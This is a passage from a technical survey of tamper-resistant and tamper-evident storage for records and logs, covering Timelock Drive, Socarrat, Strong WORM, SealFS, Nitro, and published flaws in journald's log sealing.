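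The proof also assumes that the disk stores the log as the checker wrote it. The checker cannot detect whether the disk's firmware has lost or altered a block, so the trusted computing base includes that firmware as well as the 400 lines. An attacker has few ways to reach the firmware, because the checker blocks any command from the host that is not on its short list.

Rosenblum and colleagues tested the system against ransomware with the checker running on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, connected to the host by a network cable. They ran 18 samples from well-known ransomware families and recovered the files every time. This is good evidence that the whole system works, including recovery. It is weaker evidence about a determined attacker, because the samples came from a public collection and their writers could not have designed them to defeat Timelock Drive. The proof is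 stronger evidence about that kind of attacker.

For the speed tests, which used a different setup, the researchers replayed the first 100,000 commands from each of six recorded workloads and ran several file-system benchmarks, on both a magnetic disk and an SSD. They compared Timelock Drive with a similar disk system without versioning or locks. Timelock Drive added less than 1% overhead in every workload. On the SSD, it increased running time by an average of about 0.4% and reduced throughput by about 0.5%.

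During these tests, however, the checker ran on the host itself so that the network cable would not distort the results. The tests show that the extra reads and writes add very little overhead. But the host's processor also computed the keyed hashes, and a small chip inside a disk would do this more slowly. Nobody has yet measured the speed of Timelock Drive with the kind of isolated checker its security depends on. The researchers could not find a commercial device that would let them place their own code between the host and the disk.

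They expect a manufacturer would build the checker into the disk's own controller chip. That would make it fast and cheap, but would also put it next to the firmware it is supposed to be separate from. If the two shared memory, the danger that Hsu and colleagues warned about would return, so a buyer would need to know how the manufacturer keeps them apart.

The checker's clock must also keep its time across restarts and never run backwards. It stops when the power is off, so a lock counts down only while the disk is on. On an office computer that runs eight hours a day, a 40-day lock takes 120 days to expire. This is safe for the data and avoids the need for a time server, but the host must wait longer to reuse the space.

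Timelock Drive doesn't cover physical attacks, and it doesn't stop an intruder from reading the data and threatening to publish it, as many ransomware gangs do.

### How Socarrat recognises an append

A checker can be small if it handles only numbered blocks, but then an auditor needs other software to turn those blocks back into a log. Socarrat, the USB device from Guardiola Múzquiz and colleagues, keeps the log as a readable file and works with an unmodified host, which requires much more code on the device.

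Socarrat is a single-board computer, such as a Raspberry Pi, that appears to the host as an ordinary external USB disk, so the host needs no special driver. The disk is formatted as ext4 or exFAT and contains a log file that programs can write to as usual.

A USB disk receives only requests to read or write numbered blocks. When a program adds a line to a log, the host's file system turns this into several block writes, and none of them is marked as part of an append. Socarrat therefore has to work out from the block writes what the file system is doing. Guardiola Múzquiz and colleagues call this a Reverse File System.

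The device keeps two copies of each log. The host can read and write a working copy on the disk it sees. The real log is on separate storage inside the device, which the host has no way to reach. Adding a line works like this:

1. The host's file system writes the new text to a block and updates the file's inode with its new size. These writes may arrive in either order.
2. Socarrat detects that the file has grown.
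3. It waits until the disk has been quiet for 10 milliseconds, and then for one more second, so that all the data can reach its final place.
4. It reads the new text from the working copy and adds it to the end of the real log.

If an intruder on the host edits existing entries in the working copy of the log, Socarrat does not copy the change to the real log. It treats the edit as a sign of compromise, as it does a full disk or any attempt to shorten the file. The owner can set Socarrat to respond by making the whole disk read-only, but this may reveal to the intruder that the attack has been detected. Alternatively, Socarrat can seal the real log and let the intruder go on editing the working copy. An auditor can later compare the two copies to find out what the intruder wanted to hide. However, a sealed log takes no further entries, so it will not record the rest of the intrusion.

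Administrators should also check how their server manages old logs. Many servers regularly empty or rename a log file to limit its size, and emptying the protected file would look like an attack.

### Socarrat's delay, speed and cost

The one-second wait is a safety margin, since several hundred milliseconds were enough in the researchers' tests. Programs on the host need not wait, because the device has already accepted the data. To remove an entry during the delay, an attacker would have to take over the host, break through the USB link and run privileged code on the device, all in about a second. However, the delay starts only when the data reaches the device, and the host may keep new lines in its own memory for longer.

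The fixed wait also works only if the host's file system writes the text in time. If the text arrived late, Socarrat would add zeros to the real log instead. The researchers never saw this happen, but they cannot rule it out. Socarrat can avoid the problem by using the ext4 journal, in which the file system records each update before carrying it out. If the journal includes file contents as well as metadata, Socarrat can detect exactly when an update is complete and copy it without the fixed wait. This setting gives the strongest guarantee but is clearly the slowest.

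ext4 has a lighter setting in which the journal contains only metadata and the file system should write the data to disk first. In theory that would have been enough. In tests with continuous writing, some of the data stayed in the cache for too long, so Socarrat has to wait in this setting as well.

Guardiola Múzquiz and colleagues measured the speed on four single-board computers, using a benchmark they had adapted for append-only files. Without the full-journal setting, the two slowest boards reached at least 4.2 megabytes a second and the fastest more than 63.5. Even the lowest speed is more than 3,000 times the average rate of a server that writes 100 megabytes of logs a day. The slower boards would handle almost any ordinary log, so most buyers can use the full-journal setting if they test it with their own workload first.

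The boards the researchers tested cost from about €50 to about €230. They estimated that a complete device, including a memory card and a 1-terabyte disk, would cost €100. The software is free and open source.

The main program has 8,394 lines of Go, about 20 times as many as Timelock Drive's checker. It runs on a complete Linux system, which is far larger. The researchers tested the program thoroughly, including with deliberately incomplete data and many operations at once, but did not formally verify it.

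Socarrat's designers argue that an attacker on the host can reach only the USB disk interface, which allows a limited set of operations. The commands are limited, but a compromised host can write any bytes to the disk, and Socarrat has to interpret them as file-system structures. An attacker could therefore try to construct a structure that makes the program misbehave. Socarrat is written in Go, which prevents many of the memory errors that make such attacks possible in older languages, but not mistakes in the program's logic. By the standards of Hsu and colleagues, Socarrat has a simple interface, but its trusted part is too large to verify easily.

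### What each design asks its owner to trust

| | Timelock Drive | Socarrat |
|---|---|---|
| Code that decides what to accept | About 400 lines, formally verified | 8,394 lines, tested but not verified |
| Other software in the store | The function that passes commands on, and the disk's firmware | Linux, its USB software and the firmware of its storage |
| Software on the host before the intrusion | The versioning program must work correctly | The file system must write its data in a predictable way |
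| Clock | Must not run fast | Not needed for retention |
| Delay before new data is safe | Up to an hour with hourly locking | About a second after the data arrives |
| How long old data is safe | Until the lock period after release has passed | As long as the device works |
| If an attacker takes over the store | No protection | An auditor can still detect changes to earlier entries |

Timelock Drive has much less code that an attacker could exploit than Socarrat, and it can protect any kind of data, including databases and files that change constantly. Socarrat protects only the log files chosen during setup, but it also seals each entry with a cryptographic scheme, explained in a later section, as a second defence if the first fails.

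Socarrat is the more practical choice for protecting a server's logs now, because it runs on boards that are on sale. Rosenblum and colleagues have published the code for Timelock Drive, but the drive still lacks a suitable controller. Anyone who builds a Socarrat device should use it only for logs and lock it away from the people whose actions it records. They should also install security updates for its Linux system from a separate, trusted machine, because an update through the host would give an intruder a way into the device.

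## Using a secure coprocessor when the storage server is suspect

If the company that owns the records also runs the storage server, the adversary may control the server's software from the start. Timelock Drive offers no protection then, and Socarrat lets an auditor check only entries written before the takeover. Radu Sion, a computer scientist at Stony Brook University, therefore moved the trusted part into a secure coprocessor, a small computer on a card that destroys its secrets if someone breaks open its case.

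### Two claims about hardware

Sion and Winslett criticised the compliance archives of 2007 for relying on software alone, and drew two claims from the criticism:

- WORM storage is impossible without tamper-proof hardware.
- The hardware must be active, which means that it runs part of the storage system itself and does not just hold keys for other software.

The case for a secure coprocessor is that an owner who controls the whole machine can change both a record and whatever the machine checks it against. A keyed checksum does not help if the administrator can access the key. In the patent application *Method And Apparatus For Tamper-proof Write-once-read-many Computer Storage*, Sion (2010) adds that disks fail often enough for an insider to swap in altered copies and pass this off as a routine replacement.

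So the check must rely on something the owner cannot reach. Tamper-proof hardware is only one way to provide this. Permanent media are not enough on their own, because the owner could swap the disc or cartridge, and only a reference kept elsewhere would reveal the swap.

Copies held by independent parties can protect records without special hardware. If a company sends each record to its auditor and its regulator on the day it is written, a chief executive who later rewrites the company's copy leaves the other two intact. Those copies can also be used to restore the original, which a coprocessor cannot do. The drawback is that the outsiders must stay independent and in business for decades, and they may see confidential data. Guardiola Múzquiz and Soriano-Salvador, in *Socarrat*, describe distributed ledgers, databases that many parties keep jointly, as the current way to build secure WORM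 storage, and call them complex. Secure hardware is therefore necessary for a single machine under its owner's control, but not when trustworthy outsiders keep copies.

Sion and Winslett made the claim about active hardware with the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) in mind, a cheap chip that stores keys, passwords and certificates. A TPM can record which software the computer started, but it cannot control that software or report what it is doing. The chip receives records and deletion requests through the owner's software and works with whatever that software sends. The owner might also run the software in a simulated computer to mislead the chip.

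The argument that a secure coprocessor is necessary is convincing for records that expire, because a trusted component has to know the date and decide whether to allow a deletion. It is probably too strong for a log that nobody ever deletes from. Current TPMs have counters that only go up, and can sign a counter's value together with the hash of a log entry. Software that was honest at the time of writing could number each entry this way, and an intruder who arrived later could not sign a changed entry under an old number. However, a TPM is slow and has much less physical protection than a sealed coprocessor card.

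### How Strong WORM stores and deletes a record

*Strong WORM* (Sion, 2008) presented a system built around an active coprocessor, and *Fighting mallory the insider* (2012) presented an extended version. In the design described in the patent application, an ordinary storage server contains an IBM 4764 card, and everything else in the server, including its main processor and disks, is untrusted. The card's sealed case traps heat, so the card has to be slow. It takes part in writes and deletions, while the main processor answers all reads.

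The card holds two private keys for digital signatures, key *s* for live records and key *d* for deletions. Only the holder of a private key can sign with it, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A regulator or a certificate authority certifies the public keys, so readers can safely get them from the untrusted server.

A write takes four steps:

1. The main processor writes the record to disk and tells the card where it is, along with attributes such as the retention period.
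2. The card adds one to an internal counter and gives the record the resulting serial number.
3. The card reads the record, computes its hash and makes two signatures with key *s*: S_s(number, attributes) and S_s(number, hash of the data).
4. The main processor saves the number, the attributes and both signatures in a table on an ordinary disk.

The server cannot attach the signatures to a different record because both cover the serial number, and it cannot shorten a retention period because one of them also covers the attributes.

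Venti used a tree of hashes for a similar problem. In a tree with a million records, each new record changes about 20 hashes up to the root, and the number grows with the archive. Sion avoided this growing work by making the serial numbers consecutive. The card only has to sign the two ends of the range in use, so the work per record stays the same as the archive grows. The lower bound is the lowest number of any record still under retention, and the upper bound is the latest number issued.

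A program inside the card keeps a list of upcoming expiry dates. When a record expires, the program starts erasing it and signs the record's number with key *d*. This signature replaces the record's entry in the table and proves that the deletion was legitimate. When the oldest live record expires, the card can raise the lower bound, and the server can discard the proofs below it.

Records kept under different regulations will not expire in order. If three or more expired records lie next to each other in the middle of the range, a signed pair of bounds can replace their separate proofs. Both bounds in a pair carry the same random identifier, so the server cannot combine the lower bound of one pair with the upper bound of another to hide the live records between them.

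A record under a court hold must be kept past its expiry date. The card accepts a hold only with a credential signed by the regulatory authority, and only the authority that set the hold can release it.

### Telling an expired record from a missing one

Suppose the card has given numbers 41 to 45 to five records. The signed lower bound is 42 and the signed upper bound is 45. An investigator asks the server for each record in turn:

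| Number | What the server returns | What the investigator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | The signed lower bound, 42 | The record expired and the deletion was rightful |
| 42 | The record with two valid signatures | The record is intact |
| 43 | A deletion proof for 43, signed with key *d* | The record expired before an older one did |
| 44 | Nothing | The record should be there and is missing |
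| 45 | The record with two valid signatures | The record is intact |

If record 44 is missing, the server cannot show that it expired. Only the card can sign a deletion proof, and the server cannot reuse the proof for record 43 because it contains the number 43. The server also cannot substitute record 45, because the card's signature covers that record's number too. Nor can it show that the card never issued number 44, because the upper bound is 45.

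The gap proves that a record existed, but not what it contained or who removed it. A failed disk leaves the same gap, as does a crash after the card issues a number but before the server saves the entry. A company that wants to avoid false suspicion should keep backups of both the records and the table. The backups need no special protection against forgery, because the signatures prove that a copy is genuine wherever it comes from.

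Despite its name, Strong WORM is tamper-evident storage. The card does not sit between the server and its disks, so it cannot stop the server from overwriting them. Sion shows that nobody can change or remove a record undetected, as long as the signatures and the hash function remain secure.

Sion also objected to stores that let users append to an existing record, because an insider could add exonerating text to an incriminating document. A host that keeps its log in Strong WORM would have to store each line or batch of lines as a new record, with its own number showing that the text came later.

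### How a slow card keeps up

The patent application compares the card with the main processor of a desktop computer of the time:

| | IBM 4764 card, 266 MHz | Pentium 4, 3.4 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| 512-bit RSA signatures per second | 4,200 (estimate) | 1,315 |
| 1024-bit RSA signatures per second | 848 | 261 |
| 2048-bit RSA signatures per second | 316 to 470 | 43 |
| Hashing in 64-kilobyte blocks | 18.6 MB/s | More than 120 MB/s |
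| Memory | 16 to 128 MB | 2 to 4 GB |

RSA is a signature scheme whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring a large number, whose size is given in bits. The card has special circuits for RSA, so it signs faster than the Pentium, but it hashes at less than a sixth of the Pentium's speed.

If the card does all the work at once, it can handle about 300 to 350 small records a second. Sion offers two ways to postpone some of the work when the server is busy.

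The main processor can compute the hashes, which the card then checks in a quiet period. This raises the rate to between 400 and 500 records a second, close to what two 1024-bit signatures per record would allow (848 ÷ 2 = 424). This approach requires trusting the server for a short time, which Sion justifies on the grounds that the design already trusts the owner when a record is first written.

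The card can also sign with weak 512-bit keys at first, which raises the rate to between 2,000 and 2,500 records a second, and replace the signatures with 1024-bit ones later. Sion assumed that a determined insider might break a 512-bit key in 60 to 180 minutes, so the card has to replace each weak signature before then.

The published rates for such bursts differ. Sion and Winslett gave 3,600 to 3,700 records a second for four to six hours, while *Fighting mallory the insider* gives more than 2,500 writes a second. The patent application has the most conservative figures, but even these are upper limits because they exclude disk access time. A disk access took 3 to 4 milliseconds, about twice as long as the card's share of a write, so the disks would probably have been the bottleneck.

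The patent application also says that a burst can last as long as the weak signatures do. That looks too optimistic, because the card needs time after the burst to strengthen the signatures before they expire. At 2,100 records a second, a 60-minute burst leaves 7.56 million records to strengthen. At about 424 a second, the card would need almost five hours, but the weak signatures last only 60 to 180 minutes. For the card to finish in time, the burst could last only about 12 minutes if the weak signatures hold for an hour, or 36 minutes if they hold for three. Several cards could share the work.

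Another option in the patent application avoids this deadline. During a burst, the card protects each record with a keyed hash, using a key that only the card has. This is much faster than signing, and a backlog does not become dangerous after an hour or two. But readers cannot check a record until the card has signed it.

Researchers are still studying how to postpone resource-intensive checks. *Storage Integrity in Adversarial Settings* (Burke, Sheatsley and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for untrusted storage that defers committing writes to disk and still guarantees the integrity of the data a program reads.

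WORM-SEAL, which Tiancheng Li, Xiaonan Ma and Ninghui Li published in 2009, is a lighter design for append-only data. It also relies on a small tamper-resistant component, but it keeps the hash tree that Sion gave up. The tree uses a homomorphic hash, which lets the trusted component update the root without recomputing every hash below it. The untrusted server does most of the remaining work. WORM-SEAL suits logs that keep growing, but Strong WORM is more useful for an archive that must also prove each deletion.

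### Rollback and monotonic counters

A dishonest operator could copy all the server's disks on Monday and put the copies back on Friday. The records written in between would disappear, and signatures alone would not reveal the rollback, because every signature on the restored disks would be a genuine one made by the card.

The card can expose the restoration of an older copy of the disks because it keeps the latest serial number inside its sealed case, in a monotonic counter, which can only increase. Suppose the counter stood at 5,000 on Monday and 5,400 on Friday, when Monday's copy was restored. The restored disks contain a signed upper bound of 5,000, but an investigator who reads the counter gets 5,400 and knows that 400 numbers are unaccounted for. Even if nobody reads the counter, the next record makes the table jump from 5,000 to 5,401.

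Querying the card on every read would slow the card down, so Sion prefers to timestamp the signed upper bound and have the card renew it every few minutes, even if no new records arrive. Readers reject any bound that is more than a few minutes old, so the server can hide only the newest records, and only briefly. The reader needs a roughly accurate clock that the server can't control.

Timelock Drive's counters serve the same purpose, but its checker can rebuild them from the log after a power cut. Strong WORM's counter must keep its value through a power cut, and it must be impossible for anyone to reset.

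Tampering is harder to detect if the card breaks, or if someone makes it erase itself by forcing open its casing, because nobody can then get the latest number from it. The operator could restore the disks to their Monday state and claim that the card failed that day. An outside auditor can limit this risk with little effort by collecting the signed upper bound every day. A bound collected on Thursday would show that the card was still working after Monday.

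### Enclaves and physical attacks

IBM still makes sealed coprocessors, but many newer systems instead use an enclave, a protected area inside an ordinary processor. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the operating system cannot read it. Intel and AMD build such protection into their server chips. An enclave runs at nearly the full speed of the processor, so a design like Strong WORM would need fewer shortcuts. But the memory chips are outside the processor, so someone who opens the server can reach them.

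In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks on these products, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each used a small device, built from parts costing about $50 to $1,000, placed between the processor and its memory. The attacks worked because the same data at the same address always produced the same encrypted value. In Battering RAM, the processor also did not detect when the memory returned an old value, which is a small-scale rollback. Some teams obtained the keys a processor uses to prove what software its enclave is running. Anyone with such a key could present altered software as the trusted witness.

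A full repair needs new hardware that encrypts each write differently and checks that every value is current. Intel's earlier enclaves checked that values were current, but only for a small amount of memory. Both companies treat physical attacks of this kind as out of scope for their products.

That exclusion makes enclaves unsuitable against the adversary Sion had in mind, who owns the building and has keys to the server room. For an archive on the company's own premises, a sealed card that destroys its secrets when tampered with is the better choice. An enclave makes more sense in a cloud provider's data centre, because a customer's chief executive cannot open the provider's machines.

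### When signatures weaken

Some records must be kept for longer than the cryptography protecting them will stay secure. Sion and Winslett list US workplace-safety rules that require companies to keep exposure records for 30 years. If Strong WORM signed such a record in 2008 with a 1024-bit RSA key, that key would have to remain secure until 2038.

The card signs every live record with the same key *s*, so anyone who factors the number in the public key can work out the private key and sign altered versions of every record without the card. An insider has decades to attempt the factoring.

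The largest RSA numbers factored so far are now close to 1024 bits. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Stephen Weis used Anthropic's Claude in September 2026 to adapt factoring software for graphics processors (GPUs) and factored an 896-bit number in ten days, using about 30 GPU-years of computing. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, notes that this was the second record in 16 days. The standard formula for the best general factoring method suggests that a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work, or around 900 GPU-years, which is about 11 months on 1,000 GPUs. By this rough estimate, a large company with a strong enough motive could do it.

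In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with cryptographers, had found ways to attack 1024-bit RSA keys with less work. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports improvements in both forging signatures and factoring the keys, and says that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) reports that one forgery takes about four billion requests. If each request means one signature, a 4764 card would need about 55 days to answer them. An owner who runs the server for years could wait that long more easily than an outside intruder could. Whether the forgery would work against a particular card depends on how the card formats its signatures.

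The repair is to sign the records again before anyone can break the old key. For a store like Strong WORM, this involves several steps:

1. The trusted card checks each record against its old signatures, which means reading and hashing the whole archive.
2. It signs each record's number, attributes and new hash with a stronger key. The new hash should come from a stronger function too, because Strong WORM used SHA-1.
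3. It signs the bounds and the deletion proofs again, since a forged deletion proof could hide a live record.
4. The authority that vouches for the keys sets a date after which readers must reject the old signatures.

If readers still accept the old signatures, the new ones add nothing, because a forger can simply use the weaker key.

A 4764 card would need about six days to hash a 10-terabyte archive (100 million records averaging 100 kilobytes each) and another five to seven days to make two 2048-bit signatures per record. It could accept no new records during that time. Its hashing circuits handle only SHA-1 and the even older MD5, so a stronger hash would take longer.

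In practice, the owner would move the archive to a newer card. In Sion's design, the regulator first issues a certificate that names both cards. The old card checks the certificate, the two cards authenticate each other, and the old card sends its protected state over an encrypted channel. The server then copies the records. Winslett explained that the owner's signature cannot protect records during the move, because the adversary may have the owner's key and can sign altered copies. The old card must still work and the certificate authorities must still exist, so an owner should not wait until the card is about to fail.

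Choosing a new signature scheme became more urgent in December 2026. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that AI companies had told the US government of discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, though officials said these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". The National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of sensitive government systems to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. *The NSA Urges Faster PQC Migration* (Ishikiriyama, 2026) lists firmware signing and hardware roots of trust, which include secure coprocessors, among the top priorities.

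Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, recommends signing with ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum standards. Where that is not yet possible, Valsorda reads the advisory as allowing 3072-bit RSA or the elliptic curve P-384 as a stopgap. Valsorda also infers that signatures based on 256-bit elliptic curves are broken or much weaker than people thought. The NSA has not said so directly, but a buyer of a new device would be wise to avoid these signatures. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that the two companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and said that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected.

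Newer signature schemes are not necessarily safer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers, although no production system was affected. An archive with a 30-year retention period will probably have to change schemes more than once. A buyer should therefore ask whether the device can adopt a new scheme, who can install it and how long it would take to sign the whole archive again. Signing each record under two unrelated schemes would give the owner more time if one failed.

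Signing records again with a new key does not undo changes someone made after breaking the old key, because the card would accept the forgeries and sign them. Only outside evidence from before the break, such as a hash of the archive kept by an auditor, could show which version is genuine.

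## Making altered or missing entries detectable

Using a sealed coprocessor card to detect missing records is expensive. For logs, ordinary software can detect much of the same tampering if someone outside the machine keeps a small secret or a single hash to check against. An intruder can still delete the whole log, and none of these schemes can recover it. Schneier and Kelsey add that even detection depends on the machine eventually contacting a trusted one.

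### A log with three entries

Suppose Tuesday's log has only three entries:

1. An employee's account logs in from an unfamiliar address.
2. The account starts an unknown program.
3. The program gains administrator rights.

A hash chain ties them together. For each entry, the logging program computes a hash H of the entry and the previous hash:

h1 = H(entry 1)

h2 = H(h1, entry 2)

h3 = H(h2, entry 3)

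Changing entry 1 changes all three values, so an auditor who wrote down h3 on Tuesday evening would notice. But if h3 exists only on the machine, the intruder can recompute the chain on Friday, as they could with a Venti tree.

Adding a keyed hash to each entry does not help much, because the program needs the key for every new entry and the intruder can read the key from memory.

Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed a remedy in a 1997 report, *Forward integrity for secure audit logs*. The program replaces the key after each use and erases the old one. For example, it seals entry 1 with K1, computes K2 = H(K1) and erases K1. An intruder who breaks in after entry 3 finds only K4 and can compute later keys from it, but cannot recover K3 because H is a one-way hash function. The intruder therefore cannot forge seals for entries 1 to 3, a property called forward integrity. The auditor, who has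 kept a copy of K1 elsewhere, can compute every key and check every seal.

| What the intruder does on Friday | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| Rewrites entry 1 | The seal does not match, and a new one would need K1 |
| Deletes entry 2 | The chain value for entry 3 does not follow from entry 1 |
| Deletes entry 3 | Entries 1 and 2 pass every check |
| Adds a false entry 4 | The entry passes, because the intruder has K4 |

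The last row gives the limit Schneier and Kelsey stated, which is that the seals protect only entries made before the compromise. An intruder who arrives after the program has sealed an entry but before it erases the key can also change that entry.

Schneier and Kelsey built a complete protocol around these ideas. At the start, the host sends the first key, encrypted, to a trusted machine, which confirms receipt. An intruder therefore cannot later delete the whole log and claim it never existed. The host also encrypts each entry under a key derived from the sealing key and the entry's type. The trusted machine can then let an outside reviewer read only certain types of entry, such as logins, without letting the reviewer alter them.

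Erasing the old keys is difficult because backups and snapshots keep copies of them. An intruder who finds Monday's key in a backup can compute all of Tuesday's keys. The versioned stores described earlier would keep every old key. An administrator should therefore leave the key out of backups, snapshots and versioned storage.

### Noticing that the newest entries are gone

Deleting entry 3 is an example of truncation, the removal of the newest entries. Truncation is often the most useful change an intruder can make, because the newest entries show the final steps of the break-in. The shortened log looks as if nothing more happened on the machine.

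The intruder cannot continue the log from entry 2, because the next seal would need K3. The auditor will therefore notice the truncation if they have some reason to expect another entry. Schneier and Kelsey end each log with a closing entry, after which the program erases the last key. The intruder cannot forge an earlier closing entry, so a finished log without one is suspect. This check does not work on a running server, because its log has not been closed yet.

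A running server can write a seal at fixed intervals, even when nothing has happened, so that a missing interval can be detected. It can also regularly report the number of entries to another machine, or use a counter that nobody can turn back, as Strong WORM does. With hourly reports, an intruder can remove at most about an hour of entries unnoticed. Schneier and Kelsey say an administrator can adjust this interval to the expected risk, even while the system is running.

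Machines can also record each other's chain values. If a mail server writes the web server's latest value into its own log every ten minutes, an intruder who shortens the web server's log has to alter the mail server's log as well to hide the change. This adds almost no overhead and works well as long as the two machines do not share an administrator's password.

### Eleven years of unnoticed flaws in the Linux journal

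Almost all modern Linux distributions install journald, the logging program of the systemd suite. It has offered sealing with evolving keys since 2012, but an administrator has to set up the keys first. Each key covers one period, called an epoch, which lasts 15 minutes by default. The key generator lets the auditor compute the key for any epoch without computing all the earlier ones.

The key generator was sound, but the program that checked the seals was not. Dörre and Ottenhues, in *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald*, report three flaws, all present since 2012:

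- *Dates and keys.* The checking program rejected entries that were too new for their key but accepted entries that were too old. An intruder with the current key could therefore forge entries from any earlier time, which defeated the whole purpose of sealing. The repair is to check that each entry's time falls within the epoch of the key that sealed it.
- *Quiet periods.* The program wrote no seal for an epoch without entries, so an auditor could not tell a quiet epoch from a deleted one. The repair is to account for every epoch, including the empty ones.
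- *Lookup structures.* The seals did not cover the parts of the file that help programs find entries quickly. An intruder could change them so that a filtered view, such as the entries of one service, left some out. The repair is to check these structures against the sealed entries.

Dörre and Ottenhues reported their findings to the systemd developers in January 2023, but by late March the developers had stopped replying. The researchers published the findings in June and submitted fixes in August. The developers accepted the fixes for dates and quiet periods that autumn, and systemd 255 included both in December. The fix for quiet periods is weaker than the one the researchers recommended. If journald stopped during the last complete epoch before the break-in, an intruder can still remove that epoch's later messages unnoticed. The researchers also published a patch for the lookup structures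 but do not report that the developers accepted it.

Sources disagree on whether the flaws are vulnerabilities and whether one of them has been fixed. *CVE-2023-31437 Detail*, the US National Vulnerability Database's page on the flaw in the lookup structures, marks it as disputed and says the vendor reportedly denied that any of the findings was a vulnerability. Debian's *CVE-2023-31439* lists systemd 257 and 262 as vulnerable to the flaw in dates and keys, although Dörre and Ottenhues say version 255 fixed it. Perhaps nobody has updated the entry. The listing for Debian 12 is easier to believe because that release uses version 252, which predates the reported fix.

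The date check happens when a log is verified, so an auditor should be able to catch this kind of forgery in an older host's logs by verifying them with a newer version of systemd. A newer verifier doesn't help with quiet periods, because the host itself has to write the extra seals.

Dörre and Ottenhues also defined what the seals were supposed to guarantee, which the journal's documentation had described only as protection from "unnoticed alteration". In their definition, an attacker may choose the log messages, break in at any time and take the current key. The attacker wins by producing a log that passes the check but shows different messages for the epochs completed before the break-in. The researchers proved that anyone who could do this to their corrected scheme could also forge the underlying keyed hash. The proof does not fully cover the released program, which uses the weaker repair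 for quiet periods and includes lookup structures that the model leaves out.

### One-time keys in SealFS

Evolving keys all come from one starting secret. *SealFS* (Soriano-Salvador and Guardiola-Múzquiz, 2021) instead uses a separate random key for every write. This needs much more space for keys, but storage is now so cheap that the extra space hardly matters.

SealFS is a Linux kernel module that sits on top of an ordinary file system and accepts only appends. During setup, the administrator fills a large file with random keys, copies it to a USB stick and locks the stick away. When a program adds a line to a log, SealFS does the following:

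1. It writes the line to the log.
2. It takes the next unused key from the key file and overwrites that key on the disk with random data.
3. It computes a keyed hash of the line, its length, its position in the log and the position of the key.
4. It erases the key from memory and saves the hash in a separate file.

On Friday, the intruder finds only the unused keys. To check Tuesday's entries, the auditor connects the log disk and the USB stick to a trusted computer. The stick holds every key, so the auditor can check part of a log without computing any earlier keys.

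A 32-gigabyte stick holds 32 × 10^9 ÷ 20 = 1.6 billion keys of 20 bytes each. A server that writes 100 megabytes of logs a day in 200-byte lines makes 500,000 writes a day, so the keys would last 3,200 days, or almost nine years.

The used keys can also expose truncation. An intruder cannot restore a key that SealFS has overwritten, so the key file shows how many writes there have been. The checking program has to compare this number with the last saved hash. Soriano-Salvador and Guardiola-Múzquiz say their check detects a shortened log, but their published pseudocode does not include this comparison, so anyone who adopts the scheme should confirm that the checking program does.

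In tests with 100-byte writes on an SSD, one process took 0.012 milliseconds per write with SealFS and 0.003 without. With 64 processes writing at once, the times were 0.645 and 0.052 milliseconds, so SealFS was about 12 times slower. Most of the delay came from processes waiting their turn to use the key file. Few programs spend much of their time writing logs, so most servers could tolerate the slowdown. The auditor's program verified 150,000 writes in about a second.

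Soriano-Salvador and Guardiola-Múzquiz call deleting old keys arguably the weakest point of SealFS's design. On an SSD, an old key can stay on the chip after SealFS overwrites it, so a determined intruder might recover it. They recommend the manufacturer's erasing tools for SSDs and repeated overwriting for magnetic disks.

If the system crashes or loses power before SealFS has saved a hash, the log fails its check, and the auditor cannot tell the accident from an attack. SealFS can make this less likely by writing everything to disk immediately, but that makes it far slower.

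The Socarrat device, which shares designers with SealFS, also destroys old keys as its second line of defence, so someone who breaks into the device won't find the keys that sealed its earlier entries.

### Nitro and a stricter definition

A server's audit log may record each time a program opens a file, starts another program or connects to the network, which can mean many thousands of entries a second. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a system for sealing such logs.

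An earlier system, KennyLoggings, saved a seal, or tag, with every entry. Zhao and colleagues show that this lets an intruder truncate the log if each tag covers all the entries so far. In the three-entry log, tag 2 is a valid final tag for a log that ends with entry 2, and the intruder can read it from the disk. QuickLog2, a later system, keeps only the newest tag. This prevents the truncation, but a single altered entry makes the whole log fail verification, and the auditor cannot tell where the damage begins.

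Nitro keeps one running tag in memory and occasionally saves an encrypted copy. It combines the keyed hashes of the entries bit by bit with the exclusive-or operation, written ⊕:

T3 = MAC(K1, entry 1) ⊕ MAC(K2, entry 2) ⊕ MAC(K3, entry 3)

Nitro replaces the key of the keyed hash, MAC, after each entry. To remove entry 3, the intruder would need the older tag T2. Computing T2 from T3 requires K3, which Nitro has erased. The intruder cannot read the saved copy of T2 either, because Nitro encrypted it with a one-time mask and then erased the mask. The auditor can recompute the masks and find the last saved tag that matches. All the original entries up to that tag are unaltered.

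Zhao and colleagues define the property they want, forward authenticity, as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a list of log entries.
2. The system seals them and gives the attacker the final tag, every encrypted tag, and the current key and state.
3. The attacker produces a log and a tag.
4. The attacker wins if the tag passes the auditor's check although some original entry has changed or is missing.

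A shortened log counts as a win, so KennyLoggings fails the definition. For Nitro's scheme, the researchers proved a bound on the attacker's chance of winning:

P ≤ a + b + 1/2^t

Here a and b are the chances of breaking the function that produces new keys and the one that computes the keyed hashes, and t is the length of the tag in bits. Nitro uses 64-bit tags, so the last term is about 1 in 18 billion billion. For speed, each processor core keeps its own key and tag. This multiplies the bound by 36 on the researchers' 36-core machines, but the bound is still negligible.

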